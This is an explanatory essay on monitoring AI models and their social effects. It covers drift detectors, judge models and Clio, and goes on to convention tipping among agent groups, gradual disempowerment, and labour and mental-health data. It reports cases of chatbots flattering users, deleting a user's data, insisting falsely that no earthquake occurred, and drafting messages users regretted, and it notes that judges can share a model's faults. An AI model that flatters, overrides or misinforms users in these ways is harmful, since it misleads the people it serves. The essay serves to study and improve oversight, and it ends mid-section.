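In one experiment, the share of restaurant reviews that mention ambience rose from 52% to 88%. Suppose, for simplicity, that a review scores 1 if it mentions ambience and 0 otherwise. A score of 1 then multiplies the wealth by 1.24, and a score of 0 multiplies it by 0.74. The expected multiplier is 1 when the share is 52%, but when it is 88%, the wealth from a single bet typically grows to 300 within about 37 reviews.

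The language model soon found the right question, and its detector was only slightly slower than one given the true difference from the start. A fixed monitor based on a written description of the same change was slow to detect it. Its designers had anticipated the change, but their measure captured it poorly.

A more realistic test used clinical notes at the University of California, San Francisco, where an AI system drafts notes and rheumatologists edit them. The vendor updated the system in February 2026 and disclosed little beyond the date. All the adaptive detectors reacted much faster than the fixed ones. The update reorganised the whole note, and a detector based on embeddings (numerical summaries of a text) detected this sooner than the one based on questions. But the hospital's team found the questions more useful. In one run, the share of notes from which doctors removed unnecessary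 or irrelevant content fell from 91% to 68%, which matched the doctors' impression that the drafts had improved.

Zhou and colleagues knew the date of the update and built their streams from notes from before and after it, so the test gives little evidence about false alarms over months of ordinary use. The question-based detector also cost a median of $13.59 per stream of at most 250 notes, so a provider with millions of conversations a day could run it only on small samples.

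### Reading at a provider's scale

Anthropic built Clio, a tool for surveying millions of conversations without having staff read them. *Clio* (2024) compares the tool to Google Trends. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study about extracting private information from Clio's output, describes how the tool works. A language model writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details. The system groups similar descriptions and discards groups with few conversations or users, for example fewer than 50 conversations. A model then grades each remaining group's summary from 1 to 5 for how well it protects privacy.

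An operator can compare the groups from two periods, but the result depends on what the descriptions cover. If the descriptions record only the user's request, the comparison may show that more people are asking for personal advice but not that the advice has become more flattering. Discarding small groups also hides rare changes. A fault that occurs in one conversation in 100,000 appears about ten times in a million conversations, so the operator would need about five million to get a group of 50.

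*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) reports that OpenAI used judge models to search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood had worsened. When the judge models found one, they checked whether ChatGPT had caused it, explained what had gone wrong and quoted the evidence. They then grouped the faults into common themes. OpenAI used mood only to narrow the search, not as a training target.

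Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a breach of OpenAI's Model Spec. In one, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data. ChatGPT didn't ask what the user meant or suggest a backup, and wrote code that deleted entire rows. The user discovered the mistake only after running the macro and losing the data. In another, a user who had felt a strong earthquake asked where its centre was. ChatGPT cited outdated sources and insisted that there was no evidence of a recent earthquake in the area. The judges also noticed that ChatGPT asked nearly the same follow-up question eight times in a row, which was harmless in any single reply.

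A twofold difference makes the search more efficient, but it can still leave most breaches unread. Suppose mood worsens in 10,000 of 100,000 conversations, and 2% of those contain a breach, compared with 1% of the rest. The first group then contains 200 breaches and the second 900, so judges who read only the first group would find at most 18% of all breaches. Sheahan gives the ratio but not the underlying rates, so the true share could be higher or lower.

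When the judges compared conversations with different models, they found GPT-5 less colloquial and less prone to untrue statements than GPT-4o, and GPT-5.1 better than GPT-5 at following instructions. These findings matched public feedback and OpenAI's release notes, which is good evidence that the judges pick up real differences, though OpenAI already knew about these.

OpenAI also tested the judges against human experts, using both real conversations and ones that testers had designed to provoke faults. The judges rated the severity of each fault from 0 to 7. GPT-5's ratings were closer to the experts' than those of OpenAI's older o3 model, and o3's were closer than those of the even older o1. Stronger judges were also better at balancing catching real faults against avoiding false alarms. Sheahan concludes that models released only about a year earlier weren't capable enough for this work.

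The test set contained a higher share of faults than real use does, so it understates the share of flags that would be false alarms in real use. For example, a judge might catch 90% of faults and wrongly flag 5% of sound conversations. If half the conversations were faulty, 95% of its flags would be correct, but that would fall to 15% if only 1% were faulty, so someone has to check the flags before acting on them.

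### Whether a change must also be explained

*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should not only detect a shift but also explain how a modification produced it. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a chatbot that offers medical advice. In urgent cases, the original version tells 85% of users to call for help. Fine-tuning on medical facts raises this to 90%, and a new prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning lowers it to 20%. If the auditor ignores changes of up to 10 percentage points, only the new prompt caused a shift.

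Most explanation tools examine one version of a model at a time. They might show that the latest version relies heavily on the word "mild" in a user's description of symptoms, but not whether earlier versions did. Ciaperoni and colleagues want explanations that cover both versions and the change between them. In their example, an explanation like this might show that the new version gives more weight to "mild" and less to "chest pain".

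They tried this on a small Qwen model that they had fine-tuned on bad medical advice. On 93 urgent prompts, the original model recommended urgent care 29% of the time. Fine-tuning lowered the rate significantly, by somewhere between 9 and 29 percentage points. A copy trained the same way on correct advice showed no significant change, which suggests that the bad advice caused the drop rather than the extra training.

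The original and the altered model differed most in the third-to-last layer. Copying the original's internal activity at that layer into the altered model raised the altered model's rate by 11.8 points. Copying in the other direction lowered the original's rate by 18.3 points. The same intervention at an early layer brought no significant recovery. These results are causal evidence about where the change sits in the network, at least for this model.

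But an explanation of this kind can begin only once someone has named the behaviour and found a way to measure it, so it cannot replace open-ended reading. The causal part also requires access to both versions' internals. Sometimes a good guess may be enough. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) discusses a model that answered an English prompt in Russian. Researchers used tools that examine a model's internals to help trace this to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. The paper argues that one could plausibly have guessed the cause from the behaviour alone.

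Ciaperoni and colleagues reply that without an explanation, a company can't anticipate the next shift, and a model that passes an audit may fail after a minor update. This is a stronger argument for needing an explanation to repair a model than for needing one to respond to an alarm at first. In April 2025, OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update before it knew what caused the flattery. It needed to know the cause to keep the update's improvements without the flattery.

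### When the judge changes or shares the fault

All of these methods depend on judge models, which can also drift. Zhou and colleagues warn that their guarantee against false alarms fails if the model that answers the questions changes over time. Comparing two periods largely avoids this problem if the same judge scores both sets of conversations together, but tracking a measure for months does not.

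One remedy is a frozen judge, such as an open model the operator downloads and runs with fixed settings. But judges are improving quickly. If Sheahan is right about o1, an operator who had frozen a judge of that generation would have missed many faults that a model one year newer could find. The operator can instead replace the judge periodically and have the old and new judges score the same conversations for a while, to see how much of any change in the results comes from the replacement.

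Human-labelled anchors, which Li uses to detect a change in the judge, can also correct for it. Suppose a judge flags 90% of the anchors labelled flattering and 3% of the others. If it flags 8% of live conversations, the true share of flattery is (0.08 − 0.03)/(0.90 − 0.03), or 5.7%. The provider then updates the judge, which now flags 95% of the flattering anchors and 5% of the others. With no change in the chatbot, the share of live conversations flagged rises to 10.17%. The same formula with the new rates gives (0.1017 − 0.05)/(0.95 − 0.05), again about 5.7%.

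This takes many labelled examples. With 200 anchors that aren't flattering, the old judge would wrongly flag about six and the new one about ten, a difference chance could easily produce. With 2,000, the counts would be about 60 and 100, which chance is much less likely to produce. As use changes, people also need to label new anchors, because a judge that is reliable on cover letters may not be reliable on marriage advice.

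A frozen judge can still miss the same faults as the model it evaluates. If both learned to please users, the judge may not flag a flattering reply. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5 judged GPT-4o's replies and its own. The expert labels are an independent check, but only for faults the experts noticed. Pope and colleagues found that one of their judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, but on the easier question of whether a description matched a known persona.

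Using judges from several developers reduces the risk, but models trained on similar data may still miss the same things, so people also need to read some randomly chosen conversations. A random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one example of anything that happens in 1% of conversations. The reader must still recognise the example as a fault, which is easier when the system deletes a spreadsheet than when its tone becomes slightly warmer.

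People also have to decide which differences matter. *Beyond One Output* (2026) reports on people who compare many outputs of the same model. One participant asked whether stories with different plots count as similar if they are all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido. Because text has no agreed unit of variation, participants judged such questions by reading anywhere from a handful of outputs to hundreds.

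### Private conversations and satisfied users

OpenAI's study covered only users whose settings allow the company to use their conversations to improve its models, and these users may differ from the rest. If people who confide in a chatbot are half as likely as others to allow this, a fault that affects only them will look about half as common as it is. Clio's summaries allow a company to learn from conversations that its staff shouldn't read, but the rule that protects people in small groups also hides what is happening to them. Outsiders can avoid private data by sending published prompts to two versions of a model, as Kempf and colleagues did, but this doesn't show them how use has changed.

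A more serious gap is that a search starting from worsening moods can miss harmful changes that please users, as sycophancy did in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. Sheahan reports that the judges sometimes found faults that users seemed not to have noticed, but these were in conversations where the mood had worsened for some reason. In one of her examples, ChatGPT had helped a user write a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judges found the conversation only by luck, because they read the pleas in the message as signs of the user's own distress.

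Random sampling is better than relying on complaints for finding changes that please people. Comparing samples from two periods could have turned up "the reply praises the user's idea" in April 2025 even though users liked the praise. The size of the change would still have depended on the baseline. The March version of GPT-4o already flattered users, so comparing April with March would have shown a smaller change than comparing April with the previous autumn. The conversations also would not have shown what people did after ChatGPT praised their plans.

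## The case for measuring users and society, not only the model

Researchers have to study users to find out what they did after a chatbot praised their plans. Supporters of this view also argue that a model's effects can grow while the model itself stays the same, and that no test of the model would detect that change.

A hypothetical employer receives 100 cover letters, two of them polished by a chatbot, and can still use the letters to pick out good writers. A year later, the same chatbot has polished 80 of the 100 letters, and she no longer can. If she stops asking for letters, the 20 applicants who didn't use the chatbot lose any advantage their letters gave them. The chatbot polished letters equally well in both years. The effect grew because more people used it and because the employer reacted.

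One person's reliance on a chatbot can grow too. Sharma and colleagues describe conversations of 50 to 100 exchanges or more in which Claude wrote a user's romantic messages, including the emojis, and advised how many hours to wait before sending them. Users copied the messages almost word for word and returned immediately for the next one. A judge model that graded one reply at a time would classify each as ordinary help with writing.

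### How a minority can tip a group

Some changes in a group happen suddenly. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied them in groups of AI agents that play a simple coordination game:

1. A program picks two agents at random from a group, usually of 24. Each agent chooses a letter, Q or M, without seeing the other's choice.
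2. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If they differ, both lose 50.
3. Each agent sees a record of its last few rounds, usually five. Nobody tells it that it belongs to a group.

The groups soon settled on one letter without any central instruction. To see how stable such a convention is, the researchers started with groups that had long agreed on one letter and had some agents choose the other letter every time. With too few of these committed agents, the group ended up in a mixed state. With enough of them, everyone switched. The number needed depended on the model and on which letter the group had started with:

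| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

In the Llama 3.1 groups that had agreed on M, ten committed agents converted the other 14 within the time allowed, but nine did not. The groups that had agreed on Q switched to M on their own. For comparison, Ashery and colleagues cite experiments with people in which the threshold was about 25%, and field observations in which it ranged from 0.3% to 40%.

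Tests of single agents would not have revealed the groups' preference for M. A Llama 3.1 agent with an empty memory chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with chance, yet all 40 groups that started without a convention settled on M. The preference emerged from the way agents reacted to failure. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, while an agent that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. A developer could therefore test an agent thoroughly, find it neutral and still deploy a group with a strong bias.

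The thresholds are less reliable. *Indirect tipping* (2026) reports that the critical share also varies with group size, and that in small groups it can differ substantially between runs. Ashery and colleagues ran each of their Llama 3 tests only three times. The results don't carry over to people either. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) calls social simulations with language models "still unreliable" because the agents are inconsistent and have their own biases. But a company that deploys groups of agents could run the same experiment on its own system, adding committed agents until the others switch, to estimate how much interference the group can withstand.

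### How influence could erode slowly

Other changes may be too slow for anyone to notice. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence over society without any sudden leap in AI. As AI systems get better at paid work and at producing culture, they displace people from both. Employers no longer have to consider what workers want once they can do without them. People therefore lose their say over the economy and culture as both come to depend on them less. Ordinary incentives are enough to drive this without anyone intending it, and Kulveit and colleagues think it could end in an existential catastrophe.

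Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with human-AI teams before they compete with AI alone. If the winning teams are those whose human members let the AI make their value judgements, important work could move away from what people want while people are still nominally doing it.

Comparing one year with the next can miss slow erosion, just as daily comparisons can miss a series of small model updates. Suppose an index of human influence starts at 100 and falls by 2% a year, with a random error of about 3 points in each year's value. The difference between two consecutive years then has an error of about 4.2 points, twice the real decline, so almost no annual comparison would show a significant change. After ten years the index would be down by 18 points, more than four times that error, but only a comparison with the first year would show this.

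*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises an assumption behind such scenarios, that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose influence. This assumption may not hold, because workers who lose their income buy less from the companies that replaced them, and voters may demand limits on AI long before they lose the power to impose them. The loss of influence might then stop, or lead to an open conflict that would be easy to notice. Neither side has data that could settle the matter. Human influence has no agreed unit, and the 2% in the example above is an illustrative figure that would be hard to measure in practice.

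### Separating an effect from its background

Society also changes for reasons unrelated to AI, so a monitor needs an estimate of what would have happened without AI. *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2024) provides such an estimate for scientific writing, based on the vocabulary of 14 million biomedical abstracts from PubMed, dated 2010 to 2024. Certain style words abruptly became more common after chatbots appeared.

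The method compares a word's actual frequency with the frequency expected if the trend from before chatbots had continued. Suppose a word appeared in 2.0% of abstracts in 2021 and 2.1% in 2022. Continuing that trend gives an expected 2.3% for 2024. If the word appeared in 6.3% of abstracts that year, the excess is 4 percentage points.

The excess sets a lower bound on the share of abstracts that a language model has processed. Let p be the actual share of abstracts with the word, q the expected share and u the share that a model has processed. Abstracts that no model has processed contribute at most q to p, and the others contribute at most u. So p ≤ q + u, and u is at least p − q, or 4% in the example. The true share is probably higher, because a model often edits an abstract without adding that word. Counting abstracts that contain at least one of several such words therefore raises the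 bound. Kobak and colleagues conclude that language models had processed at least 10% of the abstracts published in 2024.

This calculation can't identify which abstracts a model edited, but that isn't necessary to detect the change. A journal editor who saw one of these words in a single abstract would have had no reason to notice it. The change is visible only in the total across abstracts, and it depends on how many authors use chatbots as well as on which words chatbots overuse.

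The bound holds only if nothing else made the word more common. Covid also changed the vocabulary of medical papers, but a new disease mainly adds subject-matter words and gives authors little reason to change their style. A bigger concern is that scientists may pick up a word from chatbot-edited papers and use it in their own writing. Their abstracts would add to the excess even though no model had processed them. The excess would still be an effect of AI, but it would no longer be a strict lower bound on AI use.

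### What developers have measured in their users

Mental health is harder to measure than vocabulary. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is the source of the earlier figures for psychosis or mania (0.07% of weekly users) and emotional attachment. It also estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The newsletter Platformer puts this last group at 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. The three groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. Different people may be in crisis in different weeks, so the yearly total is probably larger than the weekly one.

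OpenAI warns that small measurement errors have a large effect on these estimates, for the same reason as with rare chatbot failures. Suppose the 0.07% were the share of users flagged by an automated system that caught 90% of real cases. If the system also wrongly flagged 0.01% of all other users, the true share would be 0.067%, or about 530,000 people. If it wrongly flagged 0.05%, the true share would be 0.022%, or about 180,000 people. Few companies could measure a false-positive rate precisely enough to distinguish these two cases.

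The estimates also don't show how ChatGPT affected these people. Some members of any large population are suicidal or psychotic, and OpenAI did not compare its users with similar people who don't use a chatbot. The figures may not show change over time either, because OpenAI says future measurements may not be comparable with these. OpenAI does report that an update to GPT-5 made undesirable replies in such conversations 65% to 80% less frequent. But that result describes the model, and OpenAI would have to follow the users to learn whether they were better off.

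In an earlier study, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, researchers from OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and had 981 other people use the chatbot daily for a month. The people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have turned to ChatGPT more often. Researchers could separate these explanations by assigning the amount of use at random.

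Sharma and colleagues tried to assess harm to users using only their conversations. With Clio, they rated 1.5 million conversations with Claude for disempowerment potential, the risk of distorting a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. Claude could mislead this person about which species live there, pressure them into putting the economy first, or write a public comment for them that doesn't express what they think. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so someone who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars is no worse off by this definition.

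About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. The researchers found that potential and actual harm were both more common where users were vulnerable, though vulnerability isn't itself a harm. Most of the harm they measured was only potential, because a transcript rarely shows what a user did next. But some users sent messages that Claude had drafted, regretted it, and came back to say things like "it wasn't me".

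Privacy rules limited Sharma and colleagues to studying one conversation at a time. They expect small distortions to compound when someone consults a chatbot for months, but they couldn't observe this. The series in which they found a rise during 2025 begins in late 2024, when chatbots were already in wide use. It therefore provides no baseline for how often people held distorted beliefs, or handed difficult decisions to someone else, before they had a chatbot to consult.

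### The employment gap among young workers

Economists have better records, and they still disagree about causes. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from ADP, an American payroll company, on 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could take over and divided them into five groups. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the others (89/110 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier, this shortfall was 15%.

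Overall figures barely show this because the youngest workers make up less than a tenth of the total. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed group grew by 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample. Few individuals would have noticed either, because the gap comes from reduced hiring. Young workers in exposed jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before. A graduate who gets no reply to an application can't tell whether the employer chose someone else or no longer fills such jobs.

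Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that these are descriptive facts and that AI may not be the cause. Some evidence does point to AI: the decline appears mainly in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it more to assist their own work. But when the researchers allow for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed groups shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9. The payroll sample may also exaggerate the gap. For 2022 to 2024 it shows a difference of 13 points, while a large national survey shows a statistically insignificant 2. Estimates from the two sources are close for professional, information and financial services and differ mostly in education, health care and public administration.

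In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) offer a rival explanation, arguing that remote work makes junior employees harder to supervise and slows their learning, so companies prefer to hire experienced people. The jobs people can do from home are largely the jobs a language model can help with. Across 683 occupations, the rankings by exposure to remote work and to AI have a correlation of 0.77. A study that measures only exposure to AI may therefore attribute an effect of remote work to AI.

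To separate the two, Lambert and Schindler analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from four countries. They estimated how much the junior share of new hires fell after 2022 for each standard step (one standard deviation) in exposure. The firm-level results, in percentage points, were:

| Exposure to | Considered alone | With the other held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Remote work | −1.88 | −1.57 |
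| AI | −1.59 | −0.45 |

Most of the apparent effect of AI disappears once the calculation includes remote work, but the reverse isn't true. Lambert and Schindler also found that companies that advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired fewer juniors than similar companies that hadn't. They had no equivalent record of which companies had adopted AI, so they could not make the same comparison for AI.

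Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the comparison as closely as they could on the payroll data and got a different answer. Allowing for remote work reduced their gap only from 18 points to 15. They also found the gap among jobs that people can't do from home, some of which, such as bank teller and receptionist, are highly exposed to AI. The disagreement may come from the data. Lambert and Schindler used hiring records mostly from LinkedIn profiles and defined juniors by job title and work history, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records and defined juniors by age.

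Other evidence on whether AI is hurting young job seekers is mixed. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young job seekers* (2026) describes research by the economist Joshua Mask, who found lower pay among new workers in occupations suited to remote work and no consistent effect of AI. The newsletter Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT existed. AI can't have started that decline, but it is hard to see why a move to remote work in 2020 and 2021 would still be widening the gap in 2026 unless something else had contributed. The two causes may also reinforce each other, since companies that adopted remote work seem to have been more likely to adopt AI later.

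### What a usable social monitor needs

Monitoring a technology's social effects requires a baseline from before people adopted it. Kobak and colleagues had decades of PubMed abstracts, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues had company payroll records, though nobody created either archive to study AI. OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before its work with MIT, when hundreds of millions of people were already using it. A company that plans to release a voice companion or an AI tutor can avoid this problem by surveying future users before the release and planning to ask the same questions afterward.

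The monitor also needs a comparison group to show what would have happened anyway. The payroll study compares exposed jobs with less exposed ones, and it also compares states. The decline among young workers in exposed jobs was sharpest in the states where people use Claude most. A provider can run a stronger test of a new feature by withholding it from a random group of users for a few months. This works for effects on individuals, such as loneliness, but not for effects like the one in the cover-letter example, where people who never used the chatbot were also affected. To measure those, a provider would have to release the feature in some towns or schools before others and compare whole communities. Both comparisons have to be made before everyone has the feature.

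Finally, someone has to state in advance which measure counts and how large a change should raise the alarm. Earlier versions of the payroll study, for example, led with estimates of 13% and 16%, which were calculated differently from the current 19%. Comparing 13% with 19% suggests that the shortfall grew by six points, but by the current measure it grew by four. The researchers explain the switch, and the simpler measure is easier to defend, but an alarm set at 15% would have gone off at different times under the two calculations.

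Setting an alarm level also lets analysts calculate the detection delay in advance. Suppose an employment gap widens by half a percentage point a month, roughly the actual pace since November 2022, and chance moves each monthly change up or down by about one point. A CUSUM test that allows one false alarm in 20 years would need about 44 months to detect the trend, by the same approximation as for chatbot failures. A sample four times as large would halve the chance movement and cut the delay to about 11 months. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* now publishes monthly employment by age and AI exposure from the ADP data, so anyone can set such an alarm for American jobs. There is no comparable public series for emotional reliance on chatbots, where the records belong to the companies that run them.

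## Whether anything measurable moves before the behaviour does

A CUSUM test on the employment of young workers can raise an alarm only after a gap has begun to widen. An early-warning signal would appear before the change and give people time to act. Ecologists and climate scientists have searched for such signals for decades, and some researchers now look for them inside AI models.

### Slower recovery near a tipping point

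The best-known signal is *critical slowing down*, in which a system recovers more slowly from disturbances as it approaches a *tipping point*. Suppose a television programme leads more people to ask a chatbot for advice about their marriages, and the number returns to normal within days because most people would rather ask a friend. If that preference weakens over the years, the number takes longer to return to normal after each similar surge. At the tipping point, it no longer returns to normal and moves to a new level.

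Let α be the recovery rate per day, so that the distance from normal is multiplied by e^(−α) each day. If small random shocks of strength s keep arriving, the correlation between one day's value and the next (the *autocorrelation*) is e^(−α), and the variance is s²/(2α).

| Recovery rate per day | Share of a shock left after three days | Day-to-day autocorrelation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5% | 0.37 | 0.5s² |
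| 0.1 | 74% | 0.90 | 5s² |

As the recovery rate falls from 1.0 to 0.1, the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.90 and the variance grows tenfold. An analyst can therefore use ordinary daily data to look for a loss of stability without knowing what is causing it.

In *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025) use this to forecast when a system will tip. Near a *fold*, a common kind of tipping point where a stable state disappears, α² falls in a straight line if conditions change steadily. If α is 1.0 today and 0.8 after 36 days, α² has fallen from 1 to 0.64. Extending the line to zero gives a forecast tipping date of day 100.

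In this example, most of the rise in autocorrelation comes late. It reaches only 0.49 on day 50 and 0.73 on day 90. The analyst also has to estimate it from past data, and an estimate from the 50 days up to day 90 would be roughly 0.6, because it averages over weeks when the system was more stable. That is about 0.2 above the starting value, but chance alone moves the difference between two such estimates by about 0.17, so ten days before the tipping point the analyst still couldn't be confident that anything had changed.

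Ashwin and colleagues list four conditions for a skilful forecast of a tipping point. Outside conditions must change much more slowly than the system recovers, random shocks must be small, the data must give a reliable estimate of the recovery rate, and the trend in that rate must continue up to the tipping point. A good fit to past data doesn't guarantee that the trend will continue. In their simulations, one system could also tip another that reacts faster, and warning signs then often appeared in the faster system only while the first was already tipping.

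### How the signal fails

A warning may come late because the analyst's measurement mixes the critical variable with unrelated fluctuations. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026) model this case in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*. In their model, the variance of the critical variable grows as one over the square root of the remaining distance to the tipping point. Suppose an alarm goes off once the total measured variance has risen by half. If the analyst measures only the critical variable, the alarm goes off with 44% of the distance left. If unrelated fluctuations make up nine tenths of the variance at the start, it goes off with less than 3% left.

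A single large random shock can also push a system out of its normal state while that state is still stable. Chekroun and Lucarini (2026), in *Ruelle-Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems*, show that recovery and the risk of such an escape follow different laws. Near a simple fold, the recovery rate is proportional to the square root of the distance to the tipping point, while the barrier that a shock must overcome is proportional to that distance to the power of 1.5. The chance of escape rises exponentially as the barrier falls. If the barrier starts at 12 times the noise level and the distance halves, autocorrelation rises only from 0.37 to 0.49, but the barrier drops to about 4.2 times the noise level and escape becomes more than a thousand times as likely.

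Chekroun and Lucarini also constructed a false alarm in a system of two linked variables. They held the recovery rates fixed and made the system amplify passing disturbances more strongly. Variance rose by three orders of magnitude and autocorrelation reached 0.9997, although the system was no closer to a tipping point. Something similar could happen to a count of complaints about a chatbot if a social network began to amplify each complaint.

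Their remedy is to compare the variance with the actual recovery rate. In the simple system in the table, α × variance ÷ (s²/2) equals 1 in both rows. If the variance rises tenfold while α stays at 1.0, the ratio is 10, and the analyst can tell that the alarm is false. To make this comparison, the analyst must find out how fast the slowest fluctuations die away, which the day-to-day autocorrelation doesn't show.

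*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) tested the theory on ten honey bee hives in northern Italy. Five had heavy mite infestations and collapsed. Beekeepers treated the other five, which survived. Sensors recorded the temperature in each hive every 20 minutes. The variance and autocorrelation of these readings often rose before a collapse, as the theory predicts, but they often rose in the surviving hives too.

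Each signal's score is the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen collapsing hive as more endangered than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5. Variance scored 0.32 with daily averages and 0.53 with the full data, while autocorrelation scored 0.48 and 0.38. A fall in mean temperature did better, at 0.57 and 0.66. But at the alarm level that best separated the two groups in the full data, this signal would have triggered an alarm in all ten hives.

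Ten hives are too few to settle how well these signals work in general, and temperature is an imperfect guide to a colony's strength. But the researchers' simulations support the same conclusion. In one-year records, no lasting signal reached statistical significance, however often they sampled. In records of 10,000 days, signals became significant only after about 1,600 days, much longer than a beekeeper can wait.

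### Why a model release is different

All of this theory assumes a slow approach to the tipping point, but a model release is an abrupt change. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to replace one set of weights with another, and no statistic computed from the old model's answers could have shown that the replacement was about to happen. Proverbio and colleagues say the theory does not cover sudden shocks of this kind.

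The idea of recovery also doesn't apply to a served model with fixed weights. If the model gives one user a strange answer on Monday, that normally doesn't affect its answers to other users on Tuesday. Recovery makes sense only where the past influences the present, as it does in people's habits, labour markets and groups of AI agents that remember earlier rounds.

Critical slowing down suits social effects better than updates, but social data are often scarce. Four years of monthly employment figures give only 48 observations, so an estimated autocorrelation would vary by more than 0.1 by chance. Groups of AI agents are more promising because an operator can disturb them on purpose. The operator could make a few agents break the group's convention and time how long the group takes to return to it, then add some committed dissenters and repeat the test. If recovery slows as the number of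 dissenters grows, the operator has a warning before the convention changes.

During a developer's training run, a model changes gradually, over thousands of small steps, so a warning could appear before anyone uses the model.

### Hidden progress before a jump in training

*Grokking* is the clearest case of a late jump in training. A small network is trained on a task such as modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. It soon gets every training example right but fails on new ones. Much later, after the training loss has stopped improving, its accuracy on new examples jumps.

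The network changes gradually inside before its test accuracy jumps. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) credits this finding to Nanda and colleagues (2023), whose *progress measures* track the circuit that solves the task and improve steadily while test accuracy is still flat. But a researcher has to know which circuit to measure, and usually learns that by studying a network that has already made the jump.

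Other researchers have looked for signals that need less knowledge of the circuit. The overall size of the weights is a common choice, but according to *ILDR* (2026) it typically shifts only at the jump or after. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports that a measure of the local shape of the loss is a better candidate. On two language-like tasks, this measure rose before the jump at every learning rate tested (five for one task, six for the other).

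A signal that rises before every jump may also rise in runs where no jump follows. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) therefore requires lead time to be reported together with the false-alarm rate. Its test used five new runs that grokked and 12 that did not. Even a detector that raised no false alarms in 12 runs could have an underlying false-alarm rate as high as 22%.

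Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, used such signals to make forecasts, with rules fixed before the test data existed. He trained 30 small transformers with the same settings but different random seeds until they learned to continue repeated sequences. The attention head that records the preceding token, the first half of the induction circuit, formed a median of 975 training steps (about 15% of the training run) before the ability appeared.

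A rule based on the loss ranked the 30 runs equally well, but it gave only 50 steps' notice, so it was detecting the jump as it happened. Partial improvements in behaviour before the jump did not help predict its timing. Howe then applied his rule, unchanged, to 20 new runs, half with a different model and half with a different artificial language. In 19 of them, the ability appeared within the predicted window of 300 steps.

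Howe also tested for false alarms by training 15 models that could not acquire the ability, either because their training text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. The signal raised no alarm in any of them. He then built a language in which a record of the preceding token was useful for another reason, and the signal raised a false alarm in all ten models that could not learn to continue sequences. Also requiring early signs of the behaviour itself eliminated these false alarms, and gave a median of 1,900 steps' notice in models that did acquire the ability.

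The 975-step gap changed with training speed. Halving the learning rate, which makes each training step smaller, made the gap 2.3 times as long. A proportional rule worked better. Across 80 runs, the alarm came about 84% of the way to the ability, so after an alarm at step 5,000, the ability should appear at about step 5,900. The rule also held for all five runs in a further blind test. The circuit also appeared before the ability in public models that Howe had not trained. The 1-billion-token snapshot of OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute AI2, had the head but not the ability. The ability was present in the next snapshot, at 21 billion tokens.

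This is good evidence that a measurable change can come before a jump in ability. But it comes from a single-author preprint and concerns one ability whose circuit researchers had already mapped.

Howe's work on 466 grokking runs shows how detectors perform without such a map. His best detector gave 10,400 steps' notice, but it lost most of that lead when he changed the training method. A probe that needed no knowledge of the task seemed to give 34,200 steps' notice, but it raised false alarms in a second test and turned out to be responding mostly to his changes to the training. A developer who wants warning of an unknown change would need something like that probe, since they can't tell a detector what to look for.

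### When narrow training changes a model's character

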